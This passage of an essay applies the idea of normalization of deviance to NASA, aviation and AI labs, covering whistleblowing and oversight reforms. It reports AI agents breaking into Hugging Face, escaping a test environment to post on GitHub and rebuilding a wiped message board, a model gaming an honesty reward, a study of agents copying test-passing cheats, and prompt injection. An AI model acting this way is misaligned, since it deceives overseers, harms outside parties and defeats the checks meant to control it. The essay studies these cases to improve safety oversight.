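That August, soon after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) records the worry that this would dilute oversight. Spreading the work might equally bring it closer to the engineers, but it also makes it less clear whom a worried employee should tell, and that kind of uncertainty had just caused problems in the July episode.

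Several executives left OpenAI in the same period. Greg Brockman, its president, said that this was not unusual and that the company was so much in the spotlight that "every departure gets scrutinized". The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* accepts his point about scrutiny but gives more attention to his statement, published the day before, that the Hugging Face incident showed "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models". Testimony from people who leave is always skewed, because satisfied employees seldom write essays about leaving, and so is testimony from people who stay, since they have jobs and usually shares to protect.

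### When the labs did stop

The labs have also halted work because of what their own staff or monitors had found. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty. It went back to an earlier version, losing three days of training, and changed the tasks. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month. It flagged over 10 percent of the tasks for problems during the freeze and put them back only after repairing them. It also temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security and related work.

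These are the strongest counterexamples to steady drift, because nobody had forced them on Anthropic and it did not yet know that its models had harmed any outsider. The January break-in had already happened, but Anthropic found it only in August. NASA, by contrast, never stopped flying to find out why gas was reaching the rings. Anthropic described these counterexamples in a post that also had to explain what had gone wrong, so it had reason to present its record favorably. It also acknowledged that flawed tasks got through anyway.

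OpenAI's larger pauses came after the break-in. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it shut down the model mainly responsible, halted two weeks of training on models meant for release and kept its biggest planned training run on hold. It also delayed its next major model, Astra. OpenAI took some of these steps because of Astra's own hacking ability rather than the incident. It had also paused a model over a smaller incident. KQED reports that on July 20, the day before OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model after that model got out of its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. The staff who dealt with that model treated an escape as a reason to stop, so the June 27 decision did not simply reflect what everyone at OpenAI had come to think normal.

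Both companies published embarrassing facts about themselves within weeks. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that OpenAI had promised a technical report, which the company delivered about a month later. GM, by contrast, took more than a decade to recall its first cars, and the public learned from investigators what its committees had done. But Forlini notes that OpenAI left out the instructions it had given the agents, and that Hugging Face's account was more technical. The companies also chose what to investigate first. Still, Meta has also reported break-ins by its models, and a lab that only wanted to protect itself could have kept quiet about incidents its victims had not noticed.

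Staff are also speaking more openly than they did in 2024. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to back an international effort on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* welcomed the letter as a landmark, but mentioned a theory that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind it. Even if that theory is wrong, signing was hardly an act of dissent for Anthropic's employees, because some of the company's senior leaders signed too. It is also easier to tell a government that the whole industry should slow down than to tell one's own manager that a test has to stop.

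## Can this drift be recognized before a disaster?

The main objection to the idea of normalization of deviance is that researchers choose cases that ended badly and then search the files for warnings. In hindsight they know which memo mattered, but the people who received it also received many others that led nowhere. Everyone who has studied the O-rings knew the outcome, but nobody knows yet whether the AI labs' records show the early signs of a disaster or only the ordinary troubles of young companies.

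### Organizations that drifted and survived

Suppose that 1,000 organizations run dangerous operations and that 10 of them will have a disaster. Nine of those 10 have come to accept some departure from their own standards, and so have 297 of the other 990, or 30 percent. Anyone who studies only the disasters will find drift in 90 percent of them. But only nine of the 306 drifting organizations, about 3 percent, will have a disaster.

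The sign is still useful. In this example, an organization that isn't drifting has about 1 chance in 700 of a disaster, and drift multiplies that risk by about 20. An inspector with a small budget should visit the 306 first, but she would usually be wrong if she told one of them that it was about to have a fatal accident. The real figures are unknown because nobody has counted the organizations that drifted and survived.

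The research literature doesn't contain that count. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) found 33 papers in four databases that applied the concept to high-risk industries. Fourteen were about healthcare, and the others covered fields such as oil and gas, rail and firefighting. Recurring themes included production pressure, a lack of bad consequences and a fading sense of risk. The review combined the themes into a model of a cycle that sustains itself until a loss occurs.

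Only one person coded the papers in the review, nobody has tested the model, and most of the papers were conceptual articles, case studies or analyses of accident reports. The search also selected papers for using the concept. The review is therefore better evidence that researchers in every sector it covered find the concept useful than that these dynamics occur in all of those sectors. Barkett and colleagues cite it as consistent evidence for the second, stronger claim.

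A few of the 33 papers looked at ordinary work. Researchers who watched train drivers found that the drivers had gradually come to interpret signals in a way that let trains run faster, and that they drove some entire journeys under cautionary signals. Experienced pilots told another team that they had got used to flying in bad weather. So it is possible to see drift without a disaster. But another paper in the review notes that such shortcuts rarely cause serious accidents and often help a plant meet its targets, which makes them hard to eliminate and means that seeing one does little to predict an accident.

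Sedlar and colleagues also describe a study by Dillon, Tinsley and others of the anomalies that NASA staff reported on shuttle missions. Reports became less frequent in the years before each of the two shuttle losses. A manager could have plotted that decline at the time, but reports would also have declined if engineers were fixing the faults. Dillon, Tinsley and the others thought that staff had stopped seeing the anomalies as anomalies. To check this before an accident, someone would have to find out whether each fault that was no longer reported had been repaired.

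### A workplace that mostly got it right

After Challenger, Vaughan looked for comparison to a risky, technical workplace where people usually caught early warning signs. She called this her "negative case" in an interview with Au (2022), *Q&A with Diane Vaughan, Author of Dead Reckoning*. She chose air traffic control and sat beside controllers in four facilities, wearing a headset. *Dead Reckoning* (2021) is based on that research.

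Air traffic controllers went through harsh training that taught them to watch all the traffic at once and to follow what their colleagues were saying. When Vaughan asked about past mistakes, they remembered every detail, often years later, including which planes were in the sky and the feeling that their hearts had stopped. *The air traffic control system and ethno-cognition* (2023), a review of Vaughan's book, stresses that much of this skill exists in the controllers' shared practice and not in written procedures.

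Controllers departed from standard procedures too, which complicates the comparison. When headquarters sent rules and equipment that didn't suit the local airspace, controllers would ask, "How can we make this work here?" Some of their workarounds succeeded so well that they became official. An outsider would see these as departures from a standard that people came to accept because nothing bad had followed. Controllers also played down the danger. One pretended the planes below the tower were a childhood train set.

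Safe and drifting organizations both adapt the rules and feel calm about risk, but they may differ in how quickly they get feedback. An air traffic controller who lets two planes get too close can see it on the screen almost at once, and so can a controller working nearby. Thiokol's engineers learned what had happened inside a joint only after a ship had towed the booster back, and even then they could not tell how close the joint had come to failing.

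Vaughan also saw the air traffic system's margin for error shrink. The FAA stopped hiring controllers from 1992 to 2004, then sped up training to catch up. Planes increasingly flew automated routes. She told Au that neither pilots nor new controllers could cope when something took a plane off its route, which she called "a continuing risk".

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners. The National Transportation Safety Board found more than 15,000 occasions in the FAA's own data since October 2021 when a helicopter and a plane had come within a nautical mile of each other near the airport, with less than 400 feet between their altitudes. The collision doesn't confirm Vaughan's warning, which was about training and automation, not helicopter routes.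 But the FAA could have recognized this danger in advance by counting the near misses it had already recorded.

### Artemis II, a warning made in advance

The Artemis II mission let people apply Vaughan's idea before anyone knew how the mission would turn out. In 2022, NASA flew its Orion capsule around the Moon without a crew on Artemis I. During the return to Earth, chunks of charred material broke off the heat shield, which NASA had not expected. *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024), an audit by the agency's inspector general, also describes unexpected melting in the bolts that join two parts of the spacecraft.

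In December 2024, NASA announced that the shield was damaged because its material was not porous enough, so gas built up inside and cracked it. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* reports that the more porous parts of the shield had not lost material in the same way, which supported this explanation. NASA kept the same type of shield for Artemis II, which would carry four astronauts, and chose a steeper path through the atmosphere that would heat the shield for much less time. According to Scientific American's *40 years after Challenger disaster, NASA faces safety fears on Artemis II* (2026), officials said that a redesign would take too long and another test flight would cost too much.

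Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who flew on the first shuttle mission after Columbia, came away angrier from a meeting that NASA's administrator had arranged to reassure him. Behind the Black's *Former astronaut once again blasts NASA decision to fly Artemis-2 manned* quotes him as saying he had watched "the exact behaviors used to construct risk and flight rationale" before Challenger. An essay in The Space Review called the new path an accepted deviation from the desired standard. In Scientific American's *NASA’s Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*, heat shield engineer Ed Pope estimated the risk of the shield failing at between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50.

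NASA's defenders included Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, who took part in the agency's review of the damage and judged the remaining risk acceptable. Paul Hill, who led an independent review, argued that the critics lacked information. The problem was so complicated that his team of experts had needed weeks to understand it, according to The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* Hill may well have been right, but his point suggests that outsiders will struggle to recognize drift, because the people with enough information to judge are mostly insiders or reviewers whom the organization has chosen and briefed.

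Artemis II launched on April 1, 2026 and splashed down safely on April 10. NASA (2026) reported that Orion's heat shield had lost much less material than on Artemis I. Lausson (2026) reports in *À 2 200 °C au retour, le bouclier d'Orion séparait les astronautes* that by October NASA engineers had counted nine damaged spots, compared with 103 on the earlier mission.

The safe landing by itself is weak evidence that the risk was low. Even on Pope's figures, the shield had an 80 to 98 percent chance of working. Someone who had thought risks of 1 in 5 and 1 in 1,000 equally plausible should still put the probability of the higher risk at about 44 percent after one safe return.

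The count of damaged spots is stronger evidence because it tests NASA's explanation. If trapped gas had cracked the shield during long heating, a shorter heating should have caused less damage, and it did. Thiokol's calculated limit on O-ring erosion was also a prediction, and when a ring exceeded it in 1985, the booster team explained the case away and kept the same argument. How an organization treats a failed prediction may be one of the better signs of drift people can see at the time. NASA's prediction for Artemis II held, so nobody saw how the agency would have treated a failed one.

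The outcome also doesn't answer Camarda's complaint that NASA made the first test of the new path with people aboard. Treating the landing as an answer would mean judging the decision by how it turned out, as readers judged Chris in the near-miss experiments. NASA has also changed what it expects. Lost material was a surprise in 2022, but in 2026 the shield could lose material and still have "performed as expected". NASA predicted some loss before the flight, which is much better than raising the limit afterwards, but the original aim was a shield that did not shed chunks.

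More flights would help settle the dispute, but this version of the shield will not fly again. NASA plans to use a different one on Artemis III in 2027. According to the essay in The Space Review, NASA may not test the new shield at full scale before it carries a crew. If managers cite Artemis II as a reason to skip that test, the critics' case will be stronger than it was in 2026.

### The argument that AI labs are drifting

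In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in an essay that Willison (2025) quotes at length in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger's main concern was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI system will read, such as a web page or email, and the system follows them. Nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore such instructions, yet companies let models take important actions after reading untrusted material, and over time they reduce human checks because "it worked last time". Rehberger thinks they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

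The argument is stronger for attacks than for O-rings, because each shuttle flight at least tested the seals. A year without a prompt-injection disaster may only mean that no competent attacker has tried. Rehberger also wrote that models will not reliably follow instructions even without an attacker. In the break-ins at Hugging Face seven months later, which fit that broader warning, OpenAI's agents were not following an attacker's instructions.

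Barkett and colleagues make the wider case in their paper of September 2026. They compare the AI labs with Challenger, the 737 MAX and the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and name four mechanisms:

- *Production pressure*, which at AI labs comes from commercial rivals and from competition between the United States and China. It makes people who want to slow down justify themselves.
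- *False assurance from prior success*. When a model passes its tests and causes no visible harm, the company trusts both the model and the tests more, and the next model starts from that level of trust.
- *Structural secrecy*. Safety teams, product teams and executives work with different information, so a finding may have no effect on a launch.
- *Erosion of independent oversight*. The labs write their own safety rules, do most of the testing and enforce the results, much as Boeing's employees certified Boeing's planes.

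Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no "smoking gun". They say their three cases illustrate how the mechanisms operate, not how often they lead to failure. They grant that the AI field discusses its dangers far more openly than NASA or Boeing did. They also admit that the evidence, including the departures of safety researchers, fits either a company learning under difficult conditions or one that is drifting.

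A larger weakness is that the first three mechanisms are present in almost any successful company. A supermarket chain has rivals, a good record and departments that don't talk to each other. The list shows that AI labs could drift, but not that they have. The fourth mechanism, the erosion of oversight, fits poorly because oversight can't erode where it barely existed. Barkett and colleagues themselves describe the outside governance of AI as still embryonic.

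### Testing the labs' own rules

Barkett and colleagues propose telling learning from drift by looking at how labs revise their safety frameworks, the rules each lab publishes on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. If a lab is learning, revisions should follow new information about safety, and thresholds should become clearer or stricter. If it is drifting, revisions should follow competitors' moves, the wording should become more permissive, and clauses that allow for competition should become entrenched. They did not run this test, but three dated revisions show how it would work.

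In April 2025 OpenAI issued a second version of its Preparedness Framework, which said that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI promised to confirm that the risks had changed, and it also promised to announce any adjustment and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. The drift hypothesis predicts this kind of clause, but Barkett and colleagues wrote more than a year later and cite this version of the framework, so they may well have had the clause in mind when they made the prediction. OpenAI could also reply that a rival's release is relevant to safety, because withholding a dangerous capability protects people less once somebody else has released it.

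Anthropic made the second revision in May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4. It narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with unusual access who might steal a model. The launch is the obvious explanation for the timing, since no competitor's move or new safety finding clearly accounts for it. The proposed test doesn't cover pressure from an organization's own schedule, although NASA's launch schedule was the main pressure on the booster team. But Anthropic also applied the stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had established that the model needed them, so the launch is evidence for both readings.

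The clearest case is Anthropic's February 2026 policy revision. The earlier policy had promised to stop training more capable models if the company's safeguards fell behind. Anthropic dropped that promise, arguing that a careful company that paused alone would leave the field to less careful ones. The new policy also committed Anthropic to publishing regular risk reports. Because the rule became looser and the company named competition as a reason, the test points to drift.

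Yet this was not normalization of deviance as Vaughan described it, because the people who gave up the promise knew they were doing so and argued for it in public. The booster team had stopped seeing its departures as departures. A company that openly lowers a standard because of its rivals may be making a serious mistake, but it is closer to weighing the risk than to overlooking it.

Dates alone can't settle much about whether a rival's release prompted a revision. If rivals release something notable every three weeks, every revision will fall within eleven days of a release, whatever prompted it. A researcher would need many revisions and a coding rule fixed in advance to find a pattern.

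The test also covers only what companies publish. In 1982, NASA formally stopped counting on the booster joint's backup ring. Anyone coding its documents would have scored the change as learning, but managers kept relying on the ring. The comparable evidence at Anthropic would be the reviewers' dismissal of alarms about flawed training tasks, which no safety framework records. OpenAI's promise to rewrite its rules after the Hugging Face incident was at least prompted by new safety information, but whether it counts as learning depends on what the new rules require and whether staff follow them.

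### What is different about AI labs

The original O-ring standard was zero erosion, and anyone could look it up. AI labs have no settled standard of that kind. Barkett and colleagues observe that when a technology is new, whatever the industry does tends to become the baseline. People then can't recognize a departure from the standard, because the standard changes along with their practice.

This is true of broad questions, such as how much testing a model needs before release, but less true of particular rules. OpenAI had told agents in training to stay off the internet, so an agent on the internet was an obvious breach. Someone looking for drift at a lab would probably learn more by listing such narrow rules and counting how often staff let a breach pass than by studying the lab's general policies.

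Measurement is also harder for AI labs. An engineer can measure the damage to a burned ring in thousandths of an inch, but a model's willingness to deceive has no agreed unit and may change when a prompt looks like a test. The testers of GPT-4o had no metric for the quality that bothered them. However, a lab can rerun an incident, as Anthropic did with the Mythos 5 break-in, while NASA could not rerun a flight.

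People at AI labs are also aware of the danger, and publish research on how their own models could go wrong. Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough if the structure stays the same, and NASA's history gives their view some support. Every manager on Columbia's last mission knew that an earlier team had been wrong about Challenger's O-rings. But foam had struck shuttles for years without destroying one, and the managers still accepted a finding that the strike on Columbia's wing posed no danger.

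### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

AI agents now do much of the labs' work, and they can pick up bad practices from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents could honestly fail the test or report it, or they could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

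Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed teammates' earlier code and marked each piece as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33 percent cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Once the file contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

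Agents sometimes copied a cheat even after a reviewer had rejected it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the file also cheated. Vaid suggests two explanations. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, since copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when Vaid added a note that auditors had overturned the verdict. The file also showed agents a method that worked, which would explain why so many copied a rejected cheat.

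Vaid's results on warnings are the closest to the history of the O-rings. Vaid had an honest agent post a message naming the faulty test and the rule. After reading the warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat carried no label, and 82 percent cheated when the file marked the cheat as accepted. Thiokol's engineers faced the same difficulty the night before the Challenger launch, when they objected to something that official reviews had already accepted.

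The resemblance has limits. NASA's engineers took years to accept erosion, analyzing each case, whereas Vaid's agents copied a cheat within minutes and had no run of harmless outcomes to reassure them. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times, but Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a rival did. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results can't show how often one would arise in real use.

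These experiments avoid the problem of hindsight. Vaid could run the same model on the same problem with and without an accepted cheat in view and see the difference before any disaster, which historians can't do with Thiokol. The effect also carried over to new work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem 70 percent of the time, even though the file was now empty, compared with 32 percent for agents that had started with an empty file.

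When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39 percent, so most of the habit disappeared with the conversation where it formed. A company could use this by starting new agents with clean records, but only if it knows where all the records are. OpenAI's responders wiped the agents' message board in early July without knowing that it mattered, and the agents had a new one within days.

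## What keeps warnings from being lost?

NASA had to fly the shuttle again with largely the same people who had run the Columbia mission. It couldn't clear their memories, as a company can when it restarts an AI agent, so the Columbia Accident Investigation Board tried to change who had the power to accept a risk.

### An authority with no schedule to keep

The board recommended an independent engineering authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It alone would grant waivers of technical standards, and it would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify for itself that each shuttle was ready to fly. After Challenger, NASA had created a safety office at headquarters, but many of the safety staff still depended on the shuttle program for their funding.

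A decision from Columbia's last weeks illustrates the board's point. NASA required the rings that attached the boosters to the fuel tank to bear 1.4 times the largest expected load, but tests found that several were too weak. To keep to the launch schedule, the chair of a meeting lowered the requirement to 1.25 after a cursory briefing.

*Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, a presentation to NASA engineers (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023), traces the recommendation to SUBSAFE, a program the US Navy created after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. A manager responsible for a submarine's schedule can't certify it alone, because separate engineering and safety offices must agree that there is physical evidence that each critical part is sound. The Navy told Congress in 2003 that it had lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, and only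 one since, the Scorpion, which SUBSAFE had not certified. The drop is very unlikely to be luck, but the Navy was also replacing its older submarines with nuclear ones, so SUBSAFE may not be the only cause.

NASA first gave the authority to "warrant holders", engineers whose funding and chain of command were separate from the programs they judged. At NASA's request, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005), in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, simulated how this arrangement might develop. They listed four ways it could go wrong: the authority might approve something unsafe, forbid something safe, take too long, or make good decisions that nobody acted on.

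Dulac and colleagues then ran the model 200 times with different settings. In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time, though its work slowly got worse as people came to see safety as a solved problem. In the rest, it lost credibility, and its overwhelmed staff issued large numbers of waivers so that flights could continue. Waivers piled up only after risk had started climbing, so counting them gave little early warning. They thought a better sign was whether the best engineers still wanted to work for the authority. The simulation depends on its assumptions and can't show how likely a collapse was at NASA.

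NASA later stopped using warrant holders. Engineering and safety staff now have their own funding and reporting lines, parallel to those of the project managers. Under rules described in *Waiver FAQs*, an official with technical authority can issue a direction about a requirement, and the program manager must accept it or appeal to higher officials.

The Engineering and Safety Center, which NASA also founded in 2003, investigates hard technical problems for the whole agency. It does not belong to any program, and it passes dissenting technical opinions to senior managers, as *Purpose, Principles, and Challenges of the NASA Engineering and Safety Center* explains. It carried out more than 850 assessments in its first 15 years, according to NASA's *A Look Back*. That figure measures how much the center is used, not how often its advice changed a decision.

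Any NASA employee can also file a formal dissent against a decision. Both sides first agree on a written description of the dispute, and each gives its own view of the risks. If they still disagree, the dissenter can take the matter up the chain of technical authority as far as NASA's administrator. Under this procedure, Kilminster could not have reversed his engineers' recommendation so easily, because somebody would have had to answer Boisjoly in writing.

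NASA calls its dissent process "data-driven" and expects the dissenter to bring a well-supported argument. Boisjoly could say only that conditions were moving "away from goodness". Hyde and colleagues partly address this problem by making officials with technical authority responsible for seeking out people who disagree and helping them collect data. They also use the word "churn" for a dispute that drags on because nobody has filed a dissent. The word might encourage people to file, or make an engineer with an unproven worry feel like a nuisance.

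### Starliner

A flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule tested these reforms in 2024. NASA had hired Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, and on June 5 it launched Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on Starliner's first crewed flight. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station, leaving it unable to move forward. The crew and ground controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked.

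Thrusters had also failed on both earlier uncrewed flights. Tests before the first of those flights had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than engineers had qualified them for, but NASA accepted the risk without resolving the problem. The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator after the mission, as saying that investigators of the earlier flights had often stopped short of the direct cause or "accepted the issue as an unexplained anomaly". The O-ring problem had begun the same way.

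Managers then had to decide whether Wilmore and Williams should come home on Starliner. Investigators for NASA later interviewed 66 people about the decision. Some felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) quotes a passage in which the officials with technical authority describe feeling that managers undervalued or ignored them. One person recalled colleagues saying, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants." It took an intervention from outside the program to make sure engineers analyzed more data before the decision.

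In September, NASA brought Starliner back empty. Another thruster failed on the way down, leaving only one working thruster to control movement in one direction. If that had failed too, anyone aboard would have died. Wilmore and Williams returned the following March on a SpaceX capsule.

The reforms failed before the launch and only narrowly succeeded after it, when the objections reached people who could act on them, which had not happened with Challenger. But the engineers also had two advantages in 2024 that were unrelated to the reforms. The astronauts could wait safely on the station, and another company could fetch them. Some interviewees suspected that managers who had worked on the shuttle still assumed that accepting the risk was the only way to bring a crew home.

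The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, criticized NASA for not declaring a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" while Starliner was in orbit. A declaration would have made it clearer who was in charge of the decision. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* quotes the panel as saying that not declaring one "weakened the institutional learning process". NASA did not classify the flight as a mishap of the most serious type until February 2026.

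The panel also blamed the contract. NASA was buying a transport service from Boeing, so it had kept its distance while Boeing developed the capsule, and NASA's engineers could not judge data they did not have. The investigators also said that the commercial crew program badly wanted two companies to succeed, and NASA accepted that this goal had influenced engineering decisions. Isaacman was describing his predecessors' failures, which is easier than describing his own, but the account rests on interviews with people at many levels.

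In 2003 the Columbia board predicted that NASA's vigilance would "inevitably dissipate over time". Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) reports that NASA's safety panel thinks technical authority needs independence from cost and schedule, the same standards in every program, enough resources, and supportive leaders. Resources are the immediate worry because the panel expected budget cuts to leave NASA with its smallest workforce since 1960 by the end of 2026.

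### Aviation's bargain with the people who make mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to TWA's.

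The FAA set up a reporting program the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA took over the reports in 1976 and still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its analysts read each report, sometimes phone the person who sent it, and then remove the names. The FAA can't use the reports for enforcement. It also usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though this does not cover accidents or crimes.

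The Aviation Safety Reporting System has received over two million reports, so pilots evidently trust it. No one knows how many accidents it has prevented, because there is no similar country without such a system to compare. Reporting is voluntary, so a rise in reports may mean that a hazard is growing or only that more people are reporting. A reporting system can also fail after the reports arrive. The FAA already had records of close passes near Reagan National Airport when a helicopter and an airliner collided there in 2025.

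Airlines also train crews to speak up. In 1978 a United flight circled Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The flight engineer mentioned the fuel several times but did not press the point. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Investigators recommended training captains to involve their crews in decisions and junior crew members to be assertive, and United began the first full program in 1981. This training, called crew resource management, teaches people to state a concern plainly, propose an action, and repeat themselves more firmly if nobody responds.

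In 2008, O'Connor and colleagues pooled 16 evaluations of such training. They found large improvements in attitudes and behavior, a moderate improvement in knowledge, and too little evidence to say whether accidents had fallen. Fatal crashes are so rare that a researcher could follow a trained airline and an untrained one for years without seeing a crash at either.

Deaths are more common in surgery, so hospitals offer a better test of remedies for lost warnings. In a 2010 study, Neily and colleagues compared 74 US Veterans Health Administration hospitals that had trained their surgical teams in methods borrowed from aviation, including speaking up, with 34 that were still waiting for training. Over a year, the death rate after surgery fell 18 percent at the trained hospitals and 7 percent at the others. The hospitals were not randomly assigned, and the program also introduced checklists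 and briefings, so speaking up may account for only part of the difference. Still, this is some of the best evidence that any such remedy saves lives.

### Company hotlines

American companies listed on a stock exchange must give employees a confidential way to report concerns about accounting, and most also accept reports about other problems. For *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) obtained nearly two million of these reports, made at over 1,000 listed companies, from a firm that supplies the reporting systems. They could therefore compare how much employees at different companies used the systems, whereas earlier researchers could often see only whether a company had one.

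Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them, so a high number of reports may not mean a company has more problems, as a manager might assume. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, a rise of one standard deviation in use of the reporting system (roughly the gap between an average company and one with heavier use than five-sixths of the others) was associated with 3.8 percent fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 9.1 percent less in settlements. The link was stronger over three years.

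*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018) compares employees who report problems internally to teenagers who bring problems to the dinner table. These teenagers do not necessarily have more problems than those who keep quiet, and they are more likely to get help.

The effect is modest. A company that would have had 100 lawsuits would have about 96. The reports may not have caused the difference, since a company that treats its employees well probably receives more reports and gives people less reason to sue. The reports concerned matters such as theft, harassment and false accounts, which people can usually recognize as wrong, unlike the hospital's inaccurate pumps.

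Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested the hotlines of 250 companies and found that a fifth had an obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line or an email address that bounced. An executive at one of those companies could have taken the lack of reports as good news. Most companies did respond promptly once a report got through, according to ProMarket.

### Deciding in advance who must prove what

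Hotlines and training don't help much if the person who finally hears a warning can dismiss it as unproven. Some rules are meant to settle, before anyone has a launch to defend, whether lack of proof is a reason to dismiss a warning.

One safeguard is a limit that automatically triggers a stop. Airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing and try again if the plane is not at the right speed and on the right path by a certain height. A 2017 study for the Flight Safety Foundation found that pilots did so on only about 3 percent of the approaches that broke the limit. Nearly all the others landed safely, which taught the pilots that the limit was too cautious. The study proposed changing the limits to ones that pilots would find credible. That may be right, but it is hard for an airline to tell whether such a change corrects an overly cautious rule or accepts an unsafe habit.

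Setting a limit in advance is useful even when people break it, because someone can count the breaches. Airlines can count them from flight recorders. NASA could not count how often staff had ignored a Starliner close call, because the rules let managers decide whether one had occurred. According to NASA, the safety panel wants declarations of close calls to be mandatory.

A second rule gives particular people the power to stop work without first winning an argument. This can be worthwhile even if most of their alarms are false, which is the usual objection. If an accident would do 1,000 times as much harm as a delay, and stopping would prevent it, an organization should stop for every alarm even if 99 percent of them are false. The night before Challenger's launch, the engineers wanted only to wait for warmer weather, so the same reasoning strongly favored a delay.

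The case for stopping work on a warning is weaker when the stop would last a year or when such warnings arrive every day. Frequent false alarms also lead people to dismiss warnings, as reviewers at Anthropic did with flags about flawed training tasks. Managers may come to resent a colleague who often stops work, and that colleague may then hesitate the next time. An organization can reduce these problems by keeping the first stop short, with enough time to run a test but not to settle the whole question.

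The third rule, that managers must answer an objection in writing and sign the answer, takes less to carry out than the others. At GM everyone could nod and leave because nobody had to record a refusal. A manager who has to answer in writing can still disagree, and a practiced manager can write a page with little in it, as Kilminster did. The main value of a written answer may be that later readers can see that somebody objected and why. Nobody seems to have tested any of these rules by comparing organizations that adopted them with similar ones that did not.

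### What employees of AI labs can report

In January 2026 OpenAI published a revised Raising Concerns Policy, which bans retaliation against employees who raise issues about AI safety, the law or company rules. Employees can go to a manager or the legal and personnel departments, or use an anonymous line that has been open around the clock since April 2024. The compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and some may go to a committee of the board. The policy also confirms that employees may report to government agencies, but they may not otherwise reveal trade secrets.

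Lawyers and personnel staff are a sensible choice for handling reports of harassment or fraud, but they are less able to judge a tester's feeling that a model is slightly off, which may not involve any violation. It is also unclear whether the policy would have helped in the Hugging Face incident, since the staff who saw the agents' message board were not, as far as anyone knows, afraid to mention it.

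In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven AI companies and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI did so after the press exposed agreements that stopped former employees from criticizing the company. Publishing a policy lets outsiders compare the rules with what former employees describe. In its October 2024 safety framework, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches to a designated officer, and a route to the board for complaints about that officer.

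California legally requires some companies to protect employees who raise warnings. SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, bars developers of the most capable AI models from punishing an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities create a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and who tells the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell the person every month what they are doing about the report. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

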